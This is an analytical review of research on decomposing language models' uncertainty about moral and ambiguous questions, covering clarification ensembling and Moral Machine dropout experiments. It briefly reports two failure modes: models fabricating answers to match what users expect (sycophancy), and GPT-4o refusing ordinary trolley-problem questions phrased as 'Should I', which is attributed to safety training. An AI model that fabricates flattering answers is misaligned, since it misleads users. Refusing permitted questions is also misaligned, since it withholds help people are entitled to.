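Jayasekera, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning*, work with existing language models and need no further training. Their prompts contain worked examples followed by the question of interest. They add an auxiliary question, let the model assign a probability to each possible answer to it, and insert each of these imagined answers in turn. The entropy that remains, averaged over the imagined answers, is

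Vₐ = Σᵤ P(u | z) × H(answer | z, u)

Here z is the auxiliary question and u is an imagined answer to it. If the model behaves like a Bayesian reasoner, Vₐ is never smaller than the aleatoric part, whatever z is. An imagined answer can remove some of the doubt about which distribution is right, but Vₐ still includes any doubt that remains. The best z is therefore the one with the lowest Vₐ, and total uncertainty minus Vₐ is a lower bound on the epistemic part. Self-conditioning is the special case in which z repeats the original question. In the example ensemble, it gives an upper bound of 0.68 bits on the aleatoric part, which is actually 0.469 bits.

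A single language model has no list of runs, so the epistemic part has to refer to something else. A theorem by the statistician Bruno de Finetti offers a candidate. It concerns exchangeable sequences, whose joint probability does not depend on the order of the items. If a model's answers could continue forever and remain exchangeable, they would have the same probabilities as answers drawn independently from a hidden distribution that was itself picked at random. The epistemic part is then uncertainty about that hidden distribution, which takes the place of the run.

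Language models are not exchangeable by default, because the position of a word in the prompt affects the output. Jayasekera and colleagues therefore try to approximately satisfy two conditions that exchangeability implies.

- Reordering the examples should not change the prediction. To approximate this, they shuffle the examples several times and average the model's predictions.
- Asking an auxiliary question without learning its answer should not change the prediction either. If "yes" has a probability of 0.18 after an imagined "no" and 0.82 after an imagined "yes", and both are equally likely, the average is still 0.5. If the figures were 0.4 and 0.9, the average would be 0.65, and the question alone would have moved the model. A filter discards the auxiliary questions that cause the largest shifts.

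They acknowledge that passing the filter does not prove that a model is Bayesian. They also set the filter's threshold by ranking the candidate questions, so some candidates get through even if all of them shift the prediction a good deal.

Repeating the original question is risky because it may break the conditions on which the bound depends. In a synthetic classification task, it shifted the averaged prediction more than a slightly altered question did with all three models. It also gave the lowest Vₐ with two of them, which would normally mean the tightest bound, but part of that low figure may come from breaking those conditions. For questions in ordinary language, Jayasekera and colleagues have another model rephrase the original.

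Their results on real questions are mixed. They tested whether the epistemic part could be used to distinguish questions like those in the prompt from questions from a different dataset. It did better than total uncertainty in four of six pairings but scored below chance in three of the six.

### The catered food

Jayasekera and colleagues also tried the method on 60 moral questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. Each question describes two scenarios and asks in which, if either, the main character does something clearly wrong by ordinary American standards of 2020. The model answered 68.3% correctly. Removing the 10% of questions with the highest total uncertainty raised its accuracy to 70.4%, while removing the 10% with the highest aleatoric estimate instead raised it to 72.2%.

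These percentages correspond to 38 and 39 correct answers out of 54, so the aleatoric estimate's advantage is one question. Removing six questions at random would do at least as well as the aleatoric estimate about 7% of the time. Jayasekera and colleagues call the results preliminary.

Jayasekera and colleagues then looked at a question they had removed using the aleatoric estimate but not using total uncertainty. In one of its scenarios, the narrator protected the catered food from their cold. The researchers point out that this is fine if the narrator stayed away from the event, but could be wrong if the narrator attended and only kept some distance from the food, since germs might still reach it. They conclude that the aleatoric estimate is more sensitive than total uncertainty to a question's inherent ambiguity.

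The explanation is plausible, but they offer it for a single example and after seeing the result. The ambiguity also arises because the scenario omits a fact that one more sentence would supply, whereas people who disagree about assisted suicide may agree on all the facts.

The estimate directly shows that imagined answers to related questions changed the model's answers less here than on the questions that only total uncertainty removed. Either an ambiguous question or a model that makes little use of the answers in its prompt would have that effect.

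### Copying, deference and dogmatism

A model can move towards an earlier verdict even when it has no epistemic uncertainty. Suppose it answers "yes" or "no" to a dilemma with equal probability, but when its prompt contains earlier answers, it repeats the latest one 64% of the time and otherwise answers afresh. After a "no", it answers "yes" with probability 0.36 × 0.5 = 0.18, the same as in the example ensemble. The mutual information between the two answers is again 0.32 bits, although the true between-run term is zero. Mutual information is not a lower bound on that term here because the next answer depends directly on the earlier one.

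The filter on auxiliary questions would not catch the copying model, since its average prediction remains 0.5, but changing the order of two earlier answers would. The copying model answers "yes" 18% of the time after "yes" and then "no", and 82% of the time after "no" and then "yes". The ensemble answers "yes" 50% of the time in either order. The researcher has to compare the two orders, because averaging them, as Jayasekera and colleagues do with their examples, gives 50% for both models.

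A model that only copies its earlier answers can pass every test of this kind. For example, a model could answer as if drawing from an urn that starts with one ball marked "yes" and one marked "no", putting each ball back with another of the same kind. Each answer makes its own repetition more likely, but the model learns nothing about morality. Yet the resulting sequences have exactly the same probabilities as tosses of the coin of unknown bias, including the one-third chance of "yes" after a single "no". The researcher cannot tell the urn from the coin using the answers alone, and so has to change what the prompt conveys about where the earlier answer came from.

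The verdict's stated source also matters for another reason. A model that recognised the verdict as its own would be right not to update on it, because its own output contains no new moral information. Johnson and colleagues get around this by presenting the model's guess as an expert's answer, and their training data establish who the experts are. With a moral question, the researcher has to specify whether the verdict comes from a random member of the public, a moral philosopher or an earlier run, which is a form of the choice that self-conditioning seemed to avoid.

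Bakman, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps*, describe two failures in models that answer questions about a supplied text. Models often rely on what they learned in training even when the text contradicts it, and some fabricate answers to match what the user expects (sycophancy). The model ought to rely on the text in that task, and Bakman and colleagues count failure to do so as part of its epistemic uncertainty. A bare moral verdict is weaker evidence than a relevant document, and it is much less clear how much a model should change its answer in response.

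Several controls could help to separate these causes.

| Control | Telltale result | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| State that a coin flip produced the earlier verdict | The model still moves towards it | Copying |
| Swap the letters that stand for the two verdicts before asking again | The model repeats the letter, not the verdict | Copying of the wording |
| Attribute the verdict to the user, then to a stranger | The model moves further for the user | Deference |
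| Specify whose judgment the model should predict | The movement disappears | Guessing which speaker is wanted |
| Ask about a coin of unknown bias | The forecast stays at 50% after a tail | Failure to update |
| Add a decisive fact to the dilemma | The verdict stays the same | Dogmatism |

The last two controls are for models whose answers don't change when they are shown an earlier verdict. One adds a decisive fact to the case, such as the mother withdrawing her request in the assisted-suicide case. If a model remains evenly split, its stability after an earlier verdict does not show that it knows the right distribution. Firm verdicts raise a separate difficulty, because two answers cannot share more information than one answer contains. If a model answers "impermissible" 98% of the time, the shared information is at most 0.14 bits, whether its firmness comes from knowledge or from being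 trained to stick to one position.

Jayasekera and colleagues ran none of these controls in their moral test. The hardest cause to rule out is probably the model's guess about what kind of speaker it should answer as. It may take an earlier "impermissible" as evidence that it should answer as a religious conservative would, and then do so. This is proper updating on evidence, so it can satisfy exchangeability perfectly, and the between-run term measures real uncertainty. But that uncertainty is about whose morality the question refers to, and a more precise prompt would reduce it, while further moral training might not.

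## What does clarifying an ambiguous moral question separate out?

If part of a model's uncertainty comes from guessing what a question means, a researcher can make the question more precise and see how much of the uncertainty disappears. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a method in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*. They keep the model's weights fixed and vary the clarification, which is text added to the question to specify one of its possible readings.

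### How the method works

Take the question "Is it wrong to read my partner's messages?" The method has three steps.

1. A language model called the clarifier writes several clarifications, such as "My partner agreed to it" and "My partner did not agree to it".
2. The model under study answers each clarified question several times, which gives one verdict distribution per clarification.
3. The researcher averages these distributions and splits the total uncertainty into a within-run and a between-run term, as with any other ensemble.

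Suppose the model gives "wrong" a probability of 0.05 when the partner consented and 0.95 when the partner did not. If both clarifications have equal weight, the average probability is 0.5 and the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Each clarified question still has an entropy of 0.286 bits, so clarifying the question removes the other 0.714 bits.

That 1 bit describes the averaged answers, which may differ from the model's answer to the original question. A model that answers the original question as if the partner did not consent will answer "wrong" about 95% of the time and seem almost certain. The split shows how much the verdict depends on consent, whether or not the model's answers to the original question reflect that ambiguity.

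The result also depends on how often the clarifier proposes each reading. If the partner did not agree in four out of five clarifications, the total falls to 0.778 bits and the clarification's part to 0.492. This weighting may be more realistic, since people whose partner agreed rarely need to ask.

Few added details will move a verdict by 90 percentage points. When Sauter and Schirmer added context to moral dilemmas, for example by replacing a stranger with a family member, most of the average shifts were between 5 and 15 points. A shift from 15% to 25% gives a between-run term of only 0.011 bits. However, Sauter and Schirmer kept the core outcomes of each dilemma the same, and consent changes a dilemma more than the context they added.

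For factual questions, Hou and colleagues label a reply of "it depends" as "Unknown" and share its probability equally among the definite answers that the model also gave. Suppose ten replies to one clarified question consist of five "wrong", one "not wrong" and four "it depends". The rule turns them into 70% "wrong" and 30% "not wrong", with an entropy of 0.881 bits, whereas the six definite replies alone have an entropy of 0.650 bits. If "wrong" is the only definite verdict, it gets 100% however many replies were "it depends". This may be reasonable for trivia, where "it depends" often means that the model doesn't know, but in ethics it can be the best answer available.

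### Why the two labels change places

In an ensemble of separately trained models, disagreement between the models counts as epistemic uncertainty because better training should remove it. Clarification is supposed to remove the ambiguity of the question instead. Disagreement between the clarified answers therefore points to ambiguity in the original question, while uncertainty that remains after clarification points to the model. With clarification, the between-run term is the aleatoric part and the within-run term is roughly the epistemic part.

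In the example, 0.714 bits are aleatoric and 0.286 are epistemic. If the probabilities 0.05 and 0.95 had come from two sets of model weights, the 0.714 bits would have been epistemic by the same arithmetic.

Hou and colleagues accept the epistemic label only on the assumption that ambiguity in the input is the sole source of aleatoric uncertainty, and they acknowledge that this departs from the usual definition. For example, "Will this fair coin land heads?" needs no clarification, so the between-run term is zero and the method counts the whole bit as epistemic, although a coin toss is the standard example of aleatoric uncertainty. Hou and colleagues also warn that the method relies on well-calibrated models, and that models may be less well calibrated outside factual questions and mathematics.

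*Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) keeps the same labels, calling the average entropy within clarifications epistemic. It reports its results with a measure from *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (2025), which keeps the clarifications but replaces Shannon's entropy with one that treats similar answers as partly the same. This makes sense for free text but could understate uncertainty about verdicts. "Wrong" and "not wrong" share most of their wording, and if the software gave them a similarity of 0.8 out of 1, an even split between them would score 0.469 bits instead of 1.

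### Tests on ambiguous factual questions

Hou and colleagues tested the method on GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. They used 200 questions from AmbigQA, a set of real search queries that annotators had marked as ambiguous or not, and checked whether the aleatoric estimate was higher for the ambiguous ones. They give the AUROC as a percentage, so 50 is no better than chance.

With clarifications written by GPT-4, the AUROC was 71.7. An ensemble that varied the worked examples in the prompt scored 53.6, and its average aleatoric estimate was the same for ambiguous and unambiguous questions. Clarifications taken from the dataset's human annotations raised the score to 89.8. Much of the error therefore came from the clarifier, which often missed readings that the annotators had found.

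The score was 81.3 on AmbigInst, a set of short tasks with ambiguous instructions, such as sorting full names alphabetically without being told whether to use first names or surnames. Hou and colleagues built the set with ChatGPT and made the ambiguities explicit. They also removed inputs whose clarifications all led to the same answer. A method that looks for differences between answers would have missed those inputs, so the score is probably somewhat inflated.

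Other researchers have since repeated the AmbigQA test with newer models. *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 72.0 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (Lee, Yoon and Lee, 2026) reports 60.7 with GPT-4 and 64.6 with GPT-5.4 mini. The studies differ in their prompts, samples and models, but better models have evidently not brought the method close to the 89.8 it reached with human clarifications.

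A clarifier can propose only the readings it is able to produce, which may not be all the valid ones. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes world ambiguity, which covers all the valid answers to a question, from model ambiguity, which covers only those a given model can produce. Its example is "Who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film, but the question is unambiguous for a model that can produce only one of these answers. Even the strongest model tested found, on average, far fewer valid answers to AmbigQA questions than the questions allow. Similarly, a clarifier that never produces a reading involving consent will make the question about the partner's messages look clearer than it is.

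### Measuring ambiguity without the answers

Nahum and colleagues argue that gaps in a model's knowledge can affect its answers and so distort the aleatoric estimate in two ways, which they call epistemic leakage. If the model can't tell two readings apart, it gives them the same answer, and the estimate misses a real ambiguity. If it responds differently to two clarifications that mean the same thing, the estimate includes an ambiguity that isn't there.

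A test for leakage kept the clarifications fixed and changed only the model that answered. Smaller models did worse at detecting ambiguity on AmbigQA, by up to 4.2 points, although the questions had not changed. Part of the ambiguity estimate must therefore have come from the model.

Their alternative estimates aleatoric uncertainty from interpretations of the question instead of answers to it. A language model writes clarifications and groups those with the same meaning, and the estimate is the entropy of the resulting interpretations. The model can also weight the interpretations by plausibility. For example, "Whose face is on the ten-dollar bill?" could refer to Canadian or Australian money but probably refers to American money. Across three benchmarks, the average AUROC was 63.3 with plausibility weights, compared with 60.9 for the best method that uses answers. The improvement came mainly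 from questions about pictures and databases. On AmbigQA with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the answer-based method scored slightly higher. The new method also used 4 to 26 times fewer output tokens.

For moral questions, leaving out the answers lets the estimate include morally relevant distinctions that don't change the model's verdict, but it also lets in irrelevant ones. Suppose 95% of a model's answers say that reading a partner's messages is wrong, with or without consent. The answer-based estimate is then zero, because consent doesn't change the verdict. Counting interpretations gives 1 bit, which describes the question better. But if the clarifier instead lists reading the messages on a phone and reading them on a laptop, with equal weight, the estimate is also 1 bit, although hardly anyone would think that difference matters.

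Nahum and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats a question as ambiguous even when all its readings have the same answer, but note that the difference between readings may matter later in a conversation. Excluding irrelevant details from a moral question requires judging which details are morally relevant, and the older method leaves that judgment to the model under study.

### Locating the ambiguity in the question

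The between-run term is a single figure, so a user can't tell from it what to clarify. Lee and colleagues divide it among the question's ambiguous phrases using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among the players who produced it together. Here the players are the phrases, and the payoff is the uncertainty that clarifying them removes.

Suppose that "read" could mean reading with permission or in secret, and that "messages" could mean private messages or a group chat that includes the user. All four combinations are equally likely, and the model answers "wrong" only when the reading is secret and the messages are private. The total uncertainty is 0.811 bits, and clarifying both words removes all of it. Clarifying either word first removes 0.311 bits, and clarifying it second removes 0.5. Crediting each word with the amount it removes when clarified second would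 give a sum of 1 bit, which is more than the total uncertainty. The Shapley value averages over the two orders, so each word gets 0.406 bits and the two shares add up to the total.

On AmbigQA, this method scored 65.8 with GPT-4, against 60.7 for input clarification ensembling, but it scored slightly lower than ensembling when both used GPT-5.4 mini. Its advantage was clearest (77.7 against 55.4) on AmbiEnt, a set of sentence pairs where an ambiguity affects whether one sentence follows from the other.

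The approach looks for ambiguity in particular phrases, but moral questions are often unclear because they leave out relevant facts. No word in "Is it wrong to read my partner's messages?" refers to consent. I treated consent as an ambiguity in "read", but a program might attach it to another word or miss it.

### Facts, words and theories

Clarifying a moral question can supply a fact, fix the meaning of a word or specify which moral theory to apply, and the formula treats all three alike.

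Whether the partner consented is a question of fact. In *ClarifyDelphi*, Pyatkin, Hwang and colleagues (2022) trained a system to generate such questions. For "offering someone a cup of coffee", the question might be who the person is, because offering coffee to a colleague is fine and offering it to a toddler is not. The system generates two answers to each candidate question, one that supports the usual verdict and one that weakens it. A second model, Delphi, then assigns probabilities to the situation being bad, OK or good under each answer. The training reward is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of probabilities. For two equally weighted clarifications, this divergence equals the between-run term.

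A system trained this way looks for clarifications that produce the highest aleatoric estimate. That helps it ask useful questions, but it makes the estimate a poor measure of ambiguity, because almost any moral verdict has an exception. For example, *ClarifyDelphi* weakens "It's bad to be a snitch" by adding that snitching would save someone's life. A fair estimate would weight such cases by how likely they are.

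People also differ over which facts to ask for. Pyatkin and colleagues had five workers write a clarification question for each situation, and at least two workers asked exactly the same question in only 10% of situations. Some of the differences were only in wording, but a different group of workers would still produce somewhat different clarifications.

The words in a moral question may also need clarifying, since "wrong" might mean forbidden or merely unkind. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) changed the wording of the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one. When the prompt asked "Should I…?", GPT-4o often refused to answer, which an earlier study had taken for a reluctance to sacrifice one person for five. When it asked "Is it morally permissible…?", all four models in the comparison converged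 on saving the five. The two wordings differ in meaning, since an act can be permissible without being what one should do, but Himmelreich attributes GPT-4o's refusals to safety training triggered by requests for advice. A between-run term for these two wordings would therefore largely measure the effect of that training rather than ambiguity in "should".

A researcher can also tell the model which moral theory to use, as in "judge by consequences only". One prompt in *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) asks the model to resolve a dilemma strictly within one named framework, such as Kantian ethics, utilitarianism or care ethics. For *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025), Ding, Jiang and colleagues gave 14 models 27 trolley scenarios under each of ten "moral philosophies", and verdicts varied considerably between philosophies. They collected one reply for each combination, 3,780 in all, so the data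 can show that a theory changes the verdict but not how uncertain a model remains under a given theory. The ten also include familial loyalty, obedience to the law and "safety first", which few philosophers would call theories, and a shorter list would give a different between-run term.

### Is a stipulated theory a clarification?

Moral questions often assume a standard without naming it, which is one reason to count the choice of standard as part of a question's ambiguity. A nurse who asks whether an act is wrong may mean wrong by the profession's code, just as someone who asks about "the president of this country" has a particular country in mind. A relativist would add that every moral question is incomplete until someone names a standard.

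Rao, Khandelwal and colleagues (2023), in *Ethical Reasoning over Moral Alignment*, argue that developers and users, not the makers of language models, should decide which values apply and write them into the prompt as an ethical policy. One of their dilemmas concerns Monica, who did most of the work on a research paper, and her friend Aisha, who wants to be first author. ChatGPT answered that Monica should not agree, but when told that she valued the well-being of others above professional duty, it answered that she might consider it. If a policy is too vague to settle a case, Rao and colleagues want the model to reply that it can't decide.

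Their formal framework also gives a reason not to count a theory as a clarification. It keeps the policy separate from the user's question, so changing the policy changes only the standard for answering the question. The clarifier prompts in Hou and colleagues' study are stricter. They forbid any change to the question's original intent, and one of them requires every added condition to rest on real-world facts, which excludes a condition like "Judge by consequences only."

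A clarification may also assume away what the user wants to know. Someone who asks whether it is wrong to read a partner's messages may be torn between respect for privacy and the good that might come of learning the truth. Telling the model to consider only consequences settles that conflict by assumption. The model might then give a firmer answer, but the moral question would be no clearer. The user can supply facts, such as whether the partner consented, but can't make a moral theory correct by choosing it.

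Tang and colleagues propose two conditions that make the disagreement more precise. A valid clarification must leave exactly one correct answer, and that answer must also be a correct answer to the original question. Specifying the 1967 film meets both conditions. Specifying whether there was consent also meets them, if consent settles the matter, because the original question could have been about a case with or without consent.

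A stipulated theory may not meet either condition. "Judge by consequences only" doesn't specify what the consequences will be, so it may not leave a single answer. Rao and colleagues found that instructions can leave room for doubt even when they are narrower than this. They asked five people to resolve four dilemmas under policies that each ranked one value above another, and each person reached the intended answer in only 45 to 51 of the 72 cases. GPT-4 reached it 93% of the time on average. It followed every consequentialist policy that specified whom or what the values applied to, but only 83% of those that stated the values in the abstract.

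Checking the other condition requires taking a position in ethics. Suppose that reading the messages is in fact wrong and that the consequences-only theory permits it. The theory then answers the original question incorrectly, so the instruction fails the condition. It meets the condition only if both verdicts are correct answers to the original question.

Even if stipulating a moral theory doesn't count as clarifying a question, the uncertainty left after clarification could be epistemic or aleatoric. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) includes questions such as "Were the Middle Ages the Dark Ages?", for which the dataset accepts both yes and no. The paper attributes the disagreement to conflicting evidence, not ambiguous wording, and still counts the uncertainty as aleatoric. Uncertainty from conflicting moral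 reasons could be aleatoric too, but a clarifier that looks only for unclear wording or missing facts would not find those conflicts.

### How the choice changes the aleatoric figure

Suppose a model answers "wrong" 5% of the time when the partner consented, whichever theory it is told to use. When the partner did not consent but will never find out, it answers "wrong" 10% of the time if told to judge only by consequences, and 90% of the time if told to treat privacy as a right. If all four combinations of facts and theory are weighted equally, the average is 27.5% and the total uncertainty is 0.849 bits.

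| What counts as a clarification | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|
| Consent only | 0.205 bits | 0.643 bits |
| Consent and moral theory | 0.471 bits | 0.378 bits |

(The first row adds up to 0.848 because of rounding.) Counting theories more than doubles the aleatoric part, although the model's answers are the same in both rows.

The researcher can avoid hiding this choice by reporting three figures instead of two. The chain rule for mutual information gives

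total = I(verdict; facts) + I(verdict; theory | facts) + remainder

which here is 0.205 + 0.266 + 0.378 bits. The middle figure shows how much the verdict depends on the theory once the facts are known, and readers can decide for themselves what to call it.

The middle figure also depends on how much weight each theory gets. *Accounting for Context* (2026) uses a framework that gives each ethical theory a credence between 0 and 1, with the credences adding up to 1. If the privacy theory has a credence of 0.9 and the consequences-only theory 0.1, the middle figure falls from 0.266 to 0.106 bits. *Where Paths Split* (2026) instead tests a prompt that gives percentage weights to deontology (the view that some acts are wrong whatever their consequences) and utilitarianism, and tells the model to decide close cases by the theory with the higher weight. This produces a single verdict distribution,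 so the uncertainty can't be split between theories, and any doubt about which theory to follow is counted in the remainder.

The aleatoric label is especially doubtful for credences. In the philosophical work behind the framework, credences are how confident someone is that each theory is correct, and more reflection or better arguments could change them. This uncertainty is epistemic in the ordinary sense, but the method labels it aleatoric if stipulated theories count as clarifications.

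## What has been found when the split is applied to moral dilemmas?

Few researchers have split a model's uncertainty about moral questions into aleatoric and epistemic parts. Jayasekera and colleagues tried it on 60 exam questions, and Scherrer and colleagues reported both terms for variation in question wording, without calling them aleatoric and epistemic. The largest study to apply the entropy identity to moral dilemmas appears to be by Kwon and colleagues, who tested 32 open models on dilemmas about a driverless car.

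### The Moral Machine as a test set

The dilemmas come from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that Awad and colleagues published in 2018. Participants saw pictures of a driverless car with failed brakes and chose which of two groups it should kill. In *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2023) turned the pictures into text and asked language models to answer "Case 1" or "Case 2". The scenarios vary nine features: the characters' species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are obeying the law, and whether the car has to swerve to spare them.

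For each feature, researchers compute an average effect, which is the difference between the probabilities of sparing the two kinds of character. People's effect for species is about 0.6, so when choosing between humans and pets, they spare the humans about 80% of the time and the pets about 20%. A model has nine such effects, and its distance from humans is the square root of the summed squared differences between its effects and theirs. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024) reports this distance for 52 models. The closest, a January 2024 version of GPT-4, scored 0.6, and the furthest scored about 2.0. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same nine features and distance.

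A model that decided every scenario by coin toss would have nine effects of zero. Based on the rounded human effects that bin Ahmad and Takemoto report, its distance from humans would be about 1.1 or 1.2, which is smaller than the distance for many real models.

### What Kwon and colleagues found

To measure uncertainty, Kwon and colleagues generated 1,000 scenarios for each of the nine features, isolating one feature at a time, and read the verdict from the probabilities of the tokens "1" and "2". To measure distance from humans, they had the models write out answers to 10,000 other scenarios that combine the features at random.

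Kwon and colleagues define a model's confidence in a scenario as (2p − 1)², where p is the probability it gives its preferred answer. Confidence is 0 at an even split, 0.04 at 60% and 0.81 at 95%. Confidence varied more between models than between features of the scenario. Most of Google's Gemma models were confident whatever the feature, while Meta's Llama models tended to be less so. People, by contrast, strongly prefer to save the larger group but have hardly any preference about whether the car should swerve. Kwon and colleagues conclude that a model's design and training affect its confidence more than the scenario's moral content does.

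They then turned on dropout in the attention layers, which control how much each word draws on the others. This set a random 5% or 10% of the attention weights to zero on each pass. Total entropy and mutual information both rose clearly, while conditional entropy (the within-run term) barely changed.

With 5% dropout, 26 of the 32 models also moved closer to humans. With 10%, 24 moved closer, seven moved further away and one did not change, and the median change was a reduction of 0.12.

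| Model | Distance without dropout | 5% dropout | 10% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 0.686 | 0.631 | 0.522 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.703 | 0.673 | 0.550 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.808 | 1.663 | 1.300 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 1.419 | 1.405 | 1.419 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.958 | 0.964 | 1.066 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.170 | 1.262 | 1.291 |

With dropout, the two large Llama models came slightly closer to humans than any of the 52 models in the earlier survey. Kwon and colleagues found that the models whose mutual information rose most tended to move furthest towards humans, whereas changes in total and conditional entropy were not significantly related to distance from humans. They attribute the better match mainly to reduced overconfidence.

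### The varied factor is the scenario

*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) restates the usual epistemic term, which compares a model's output under different parameters. Kwon and colleagues mention this term when discussing earlier research, but their own formulas average over scenarios even when dropout changes the model, and they don't call the result epistemic.

Three imaginary models illustrate what the between-run term measures. All three answer scenarios in which the car can spare either a younger or an older group, and "Case 1" spares the younger group in half of them. The first model gives a probability of 0.95 to the answer that spares the younger group. The second always gives 0.95 to "Case 1", and the third always gives 0.5 to each answer. The table shows each model's total uncertainty as the sum of the within-run and between-run terms, in bits.

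| Model | Verdict recorded as "Case 1" or "Case 2" | Verdict recorded as "spare younger" or "spare older" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 for the younger group | 1 = 0.286 + 0.714 | 0.286 = 0.286 + 0 |
| 0.95 for "Case 1" | 0.286 = 0.286 + 0 | 1 = 0.286 + 0.714 |
| 0.5 for each | 1 = 1 + 0 | 1 = 1 + 0 |

The middle column uses the formulas of Kwon and colleagues, who define the verdict as one of the two case numbers. In that column, one model has the highest between-run term even though it has a firm moral preference, and the model that ignores the characters has a between-run term of zero. If the researcher instead records which group the model spared, the order of these two models reverses, although neither model's answers have changed.

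The first two models also have the same confidence in every scenario, 0.81. This weakens the conclusion that moral content has little influence on confidence, because a model could follow the characters for one feature and the case number for another, and be equally confident in both.

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found signs of such a mixture in Llama-3.1-70B. For each of six features, they took about 1,000 scenarios and compared three answers to each scenario. One answer was to the original prompt, and the other two were to prompts that reversed the order of the outcomes, labelled "Case 1" and "Case 2" in one and "(A)" and "(B)" in the other. The three answers differed on whom to spare in 4% of the scenarios about species and 16% of those about group size. They differed in 73% of the scenarios about age and 76% of those about gender,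 close to the 75% expected if each answer were a coin toss.

A model's answers can also depend on the case because the model misreads it. When Takemoto asked Google's PaLM 2 why it had chosen to spare the smaller of two groups, it often answered that fewer people would die. A model that consistently misreads the scenarios this way has as high a between-run term as one that reads them correctly and favors larger groups.

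### Did dropout reduce label bias?

Total entropy also has a different meaning in the middle column of the table, where it depends only on the average probability of "Case 1". If each group appears equally often under each label, a model that favours neither label has an average of 50% and a total entropy of 1 bit, whatever its moral views. A total below 1 bit then shows label bias, and a rise in the total means the bias has weakened.

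This argument requires balanced sides. The original website randomised which outcome appeared on the left, according to *Data and code on the Moral Machine experiment on large language models* (2023). Takemoto's text version did not balance them. Oh and Demberg counted the scenarios it produced and found that each kind of character fell under the same label about 75% of the time for six of the features, and always for two others.

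Kwon and colleagues do not say whether they balanced the sides in their uncertainty scenarios. Swerving is "Case 1" in four of the nine sample prompts in their appendix and "Case 2" in the other five, so its label is no longer fixed. But the appendix has only one example per feature, so readers can't tell whether, say, older characters appeared equally often under each label.

If the sides were balanced, the rise in total entropy means that dropout weakened label bias. The other two results are compatible with this. Suppose a model gives "Case 1" a probability of 99% when that answer spares the younger group and 50% when it spares the older one, and dropout changes these figures to 87.6% and 12.4%.

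| | Total | Within-run term | Between-run term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before dropout | 0.819 bits | 0.540 | 0.279 |
| After dropout | 1 bit | 0.541 | 0.459 |

The total and the between-run term each rise by about 0.18 bits, while the within-run term hardly changes. Kwon and colleagues report the same pattern. Yet the model's preference for the younger group weakens slightly. Before dropout, the logit gap in favour of "Case 1" is 4.60 in one kind of scenario and 0 in the other. A preference of 2.30 for the younger group and a bias of 2.30 towards "Case 1" would together produce these gaps. After dropout, the preference is 1.96 and the bias is zero.

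Dropout may also add to the between-run term. If each scenario gets only one pass, the random choice of ignored weights may push the verdict towards "Case 1" in one scenario and "Case 2" in the next, and the formula counts this scatter as dependence on the scenario. By running each scenario many times, a researcher could compute separately how much the verdict depends on the scenario and how much on the ignored weights. The second figure would be much closer to the usual epistemic term.

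One result counts against label bias as the whole explanation. If weaker bias had brought the models closer to humans, the models whose total entropy rose most should also have moved closest, but Kwon and colleagues found no significant relationship between the two. With only 32 models, this is weak evidence, particularly since entropy changes little when probabilities shift near an even split.

### Does a shorter distance mean less overconfidence?

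Kwon and colleagues' explanation of the shorter distances doesn't fit well with the nearly unchanged conditional entropy. If the uncertainty within scenarios stayed the same, the models were on average about as sure of each answer with dropout as without it. The explanation could still be right, because some models may have become less confident while others became more so, and because the distances come from the other set of scenarios, for which the study reports no entropies. But the split provides no evidence that overconfidence fell.

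The distances could also have shrunk for reasons that have little to do with moral judgment. Without dropout, 18 of the 32 models were more than 1.2 from humans, so replacing their answers with coin flips would have brought them closer. With 10% dropout, 14 of these 18 moved closer, including the three models with the largest gains (Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-8B), which ended between 1.16 and 1.34.

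Label bias can produce large distances in this set because Kwon and colleagues followed Takemoto's setup. Their figures without dropout are close to those of bin Ahmad and Takemoto (0.703 and 0.7 for Llama-3.1-70B, 1.570 and 1.6 for Llama-3.1-8B), which suggests both studies used similarly unbalanced scenarios. With the imbalance Oh and Demberg found, a model that always answers "Case 1" would appear to have effects of about 0.5 in size for six features and 1 for two. Its distance from humans would be at least about 1.5, even if all these effects pointed the same way as people's. Making it answer at random instead would therefore shorten the distance without giving it any moral preference.

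Random choice cannot explain the results for the large Llama models, which were already much closer to humans than a coin toss would be. Label bias is also a less likely explanation for Llama-3.1-70B. When Oh and Demberg tested it on balanced scenarios, it chose "Case 1" 46% of the time and "Case 2" 53%, and gave no valid answer in the rest. This model's improvement from 0.703 to 0.550 is the best evidence that dropout did more than add noise. Dropout may have weakened preferences that were stronger than people's. Takemoto had found that models tend to be more uncompromising than humans, and shrinking an effect of 0.9 by a third gives the human value of 0.6. That would reduce overconfidence in a sense, but a model that spares humans at random 80% of the time matches the human average without reasoning as any particular person does.

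Two further checks add little. Kwon and colleagues repeated the test with "Option A" and "Option B" in place of the case numbers, and most of the gains remained, although the gain for Llama-3.2-3B fell from 0.28 to 0.11. Renaming the labels doesn't balance the sides, so the same bias could explain these gains. The researchers also had three people answer 100 questions without knowing the model's answers. With dropout, the mean squared error between Qwen3-1.7B's answers and the people's average choices fell from 0.369 to 0.263. A forecast of 50% for every question would have had a lower error, at most 0.25.

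### Asking in both orders

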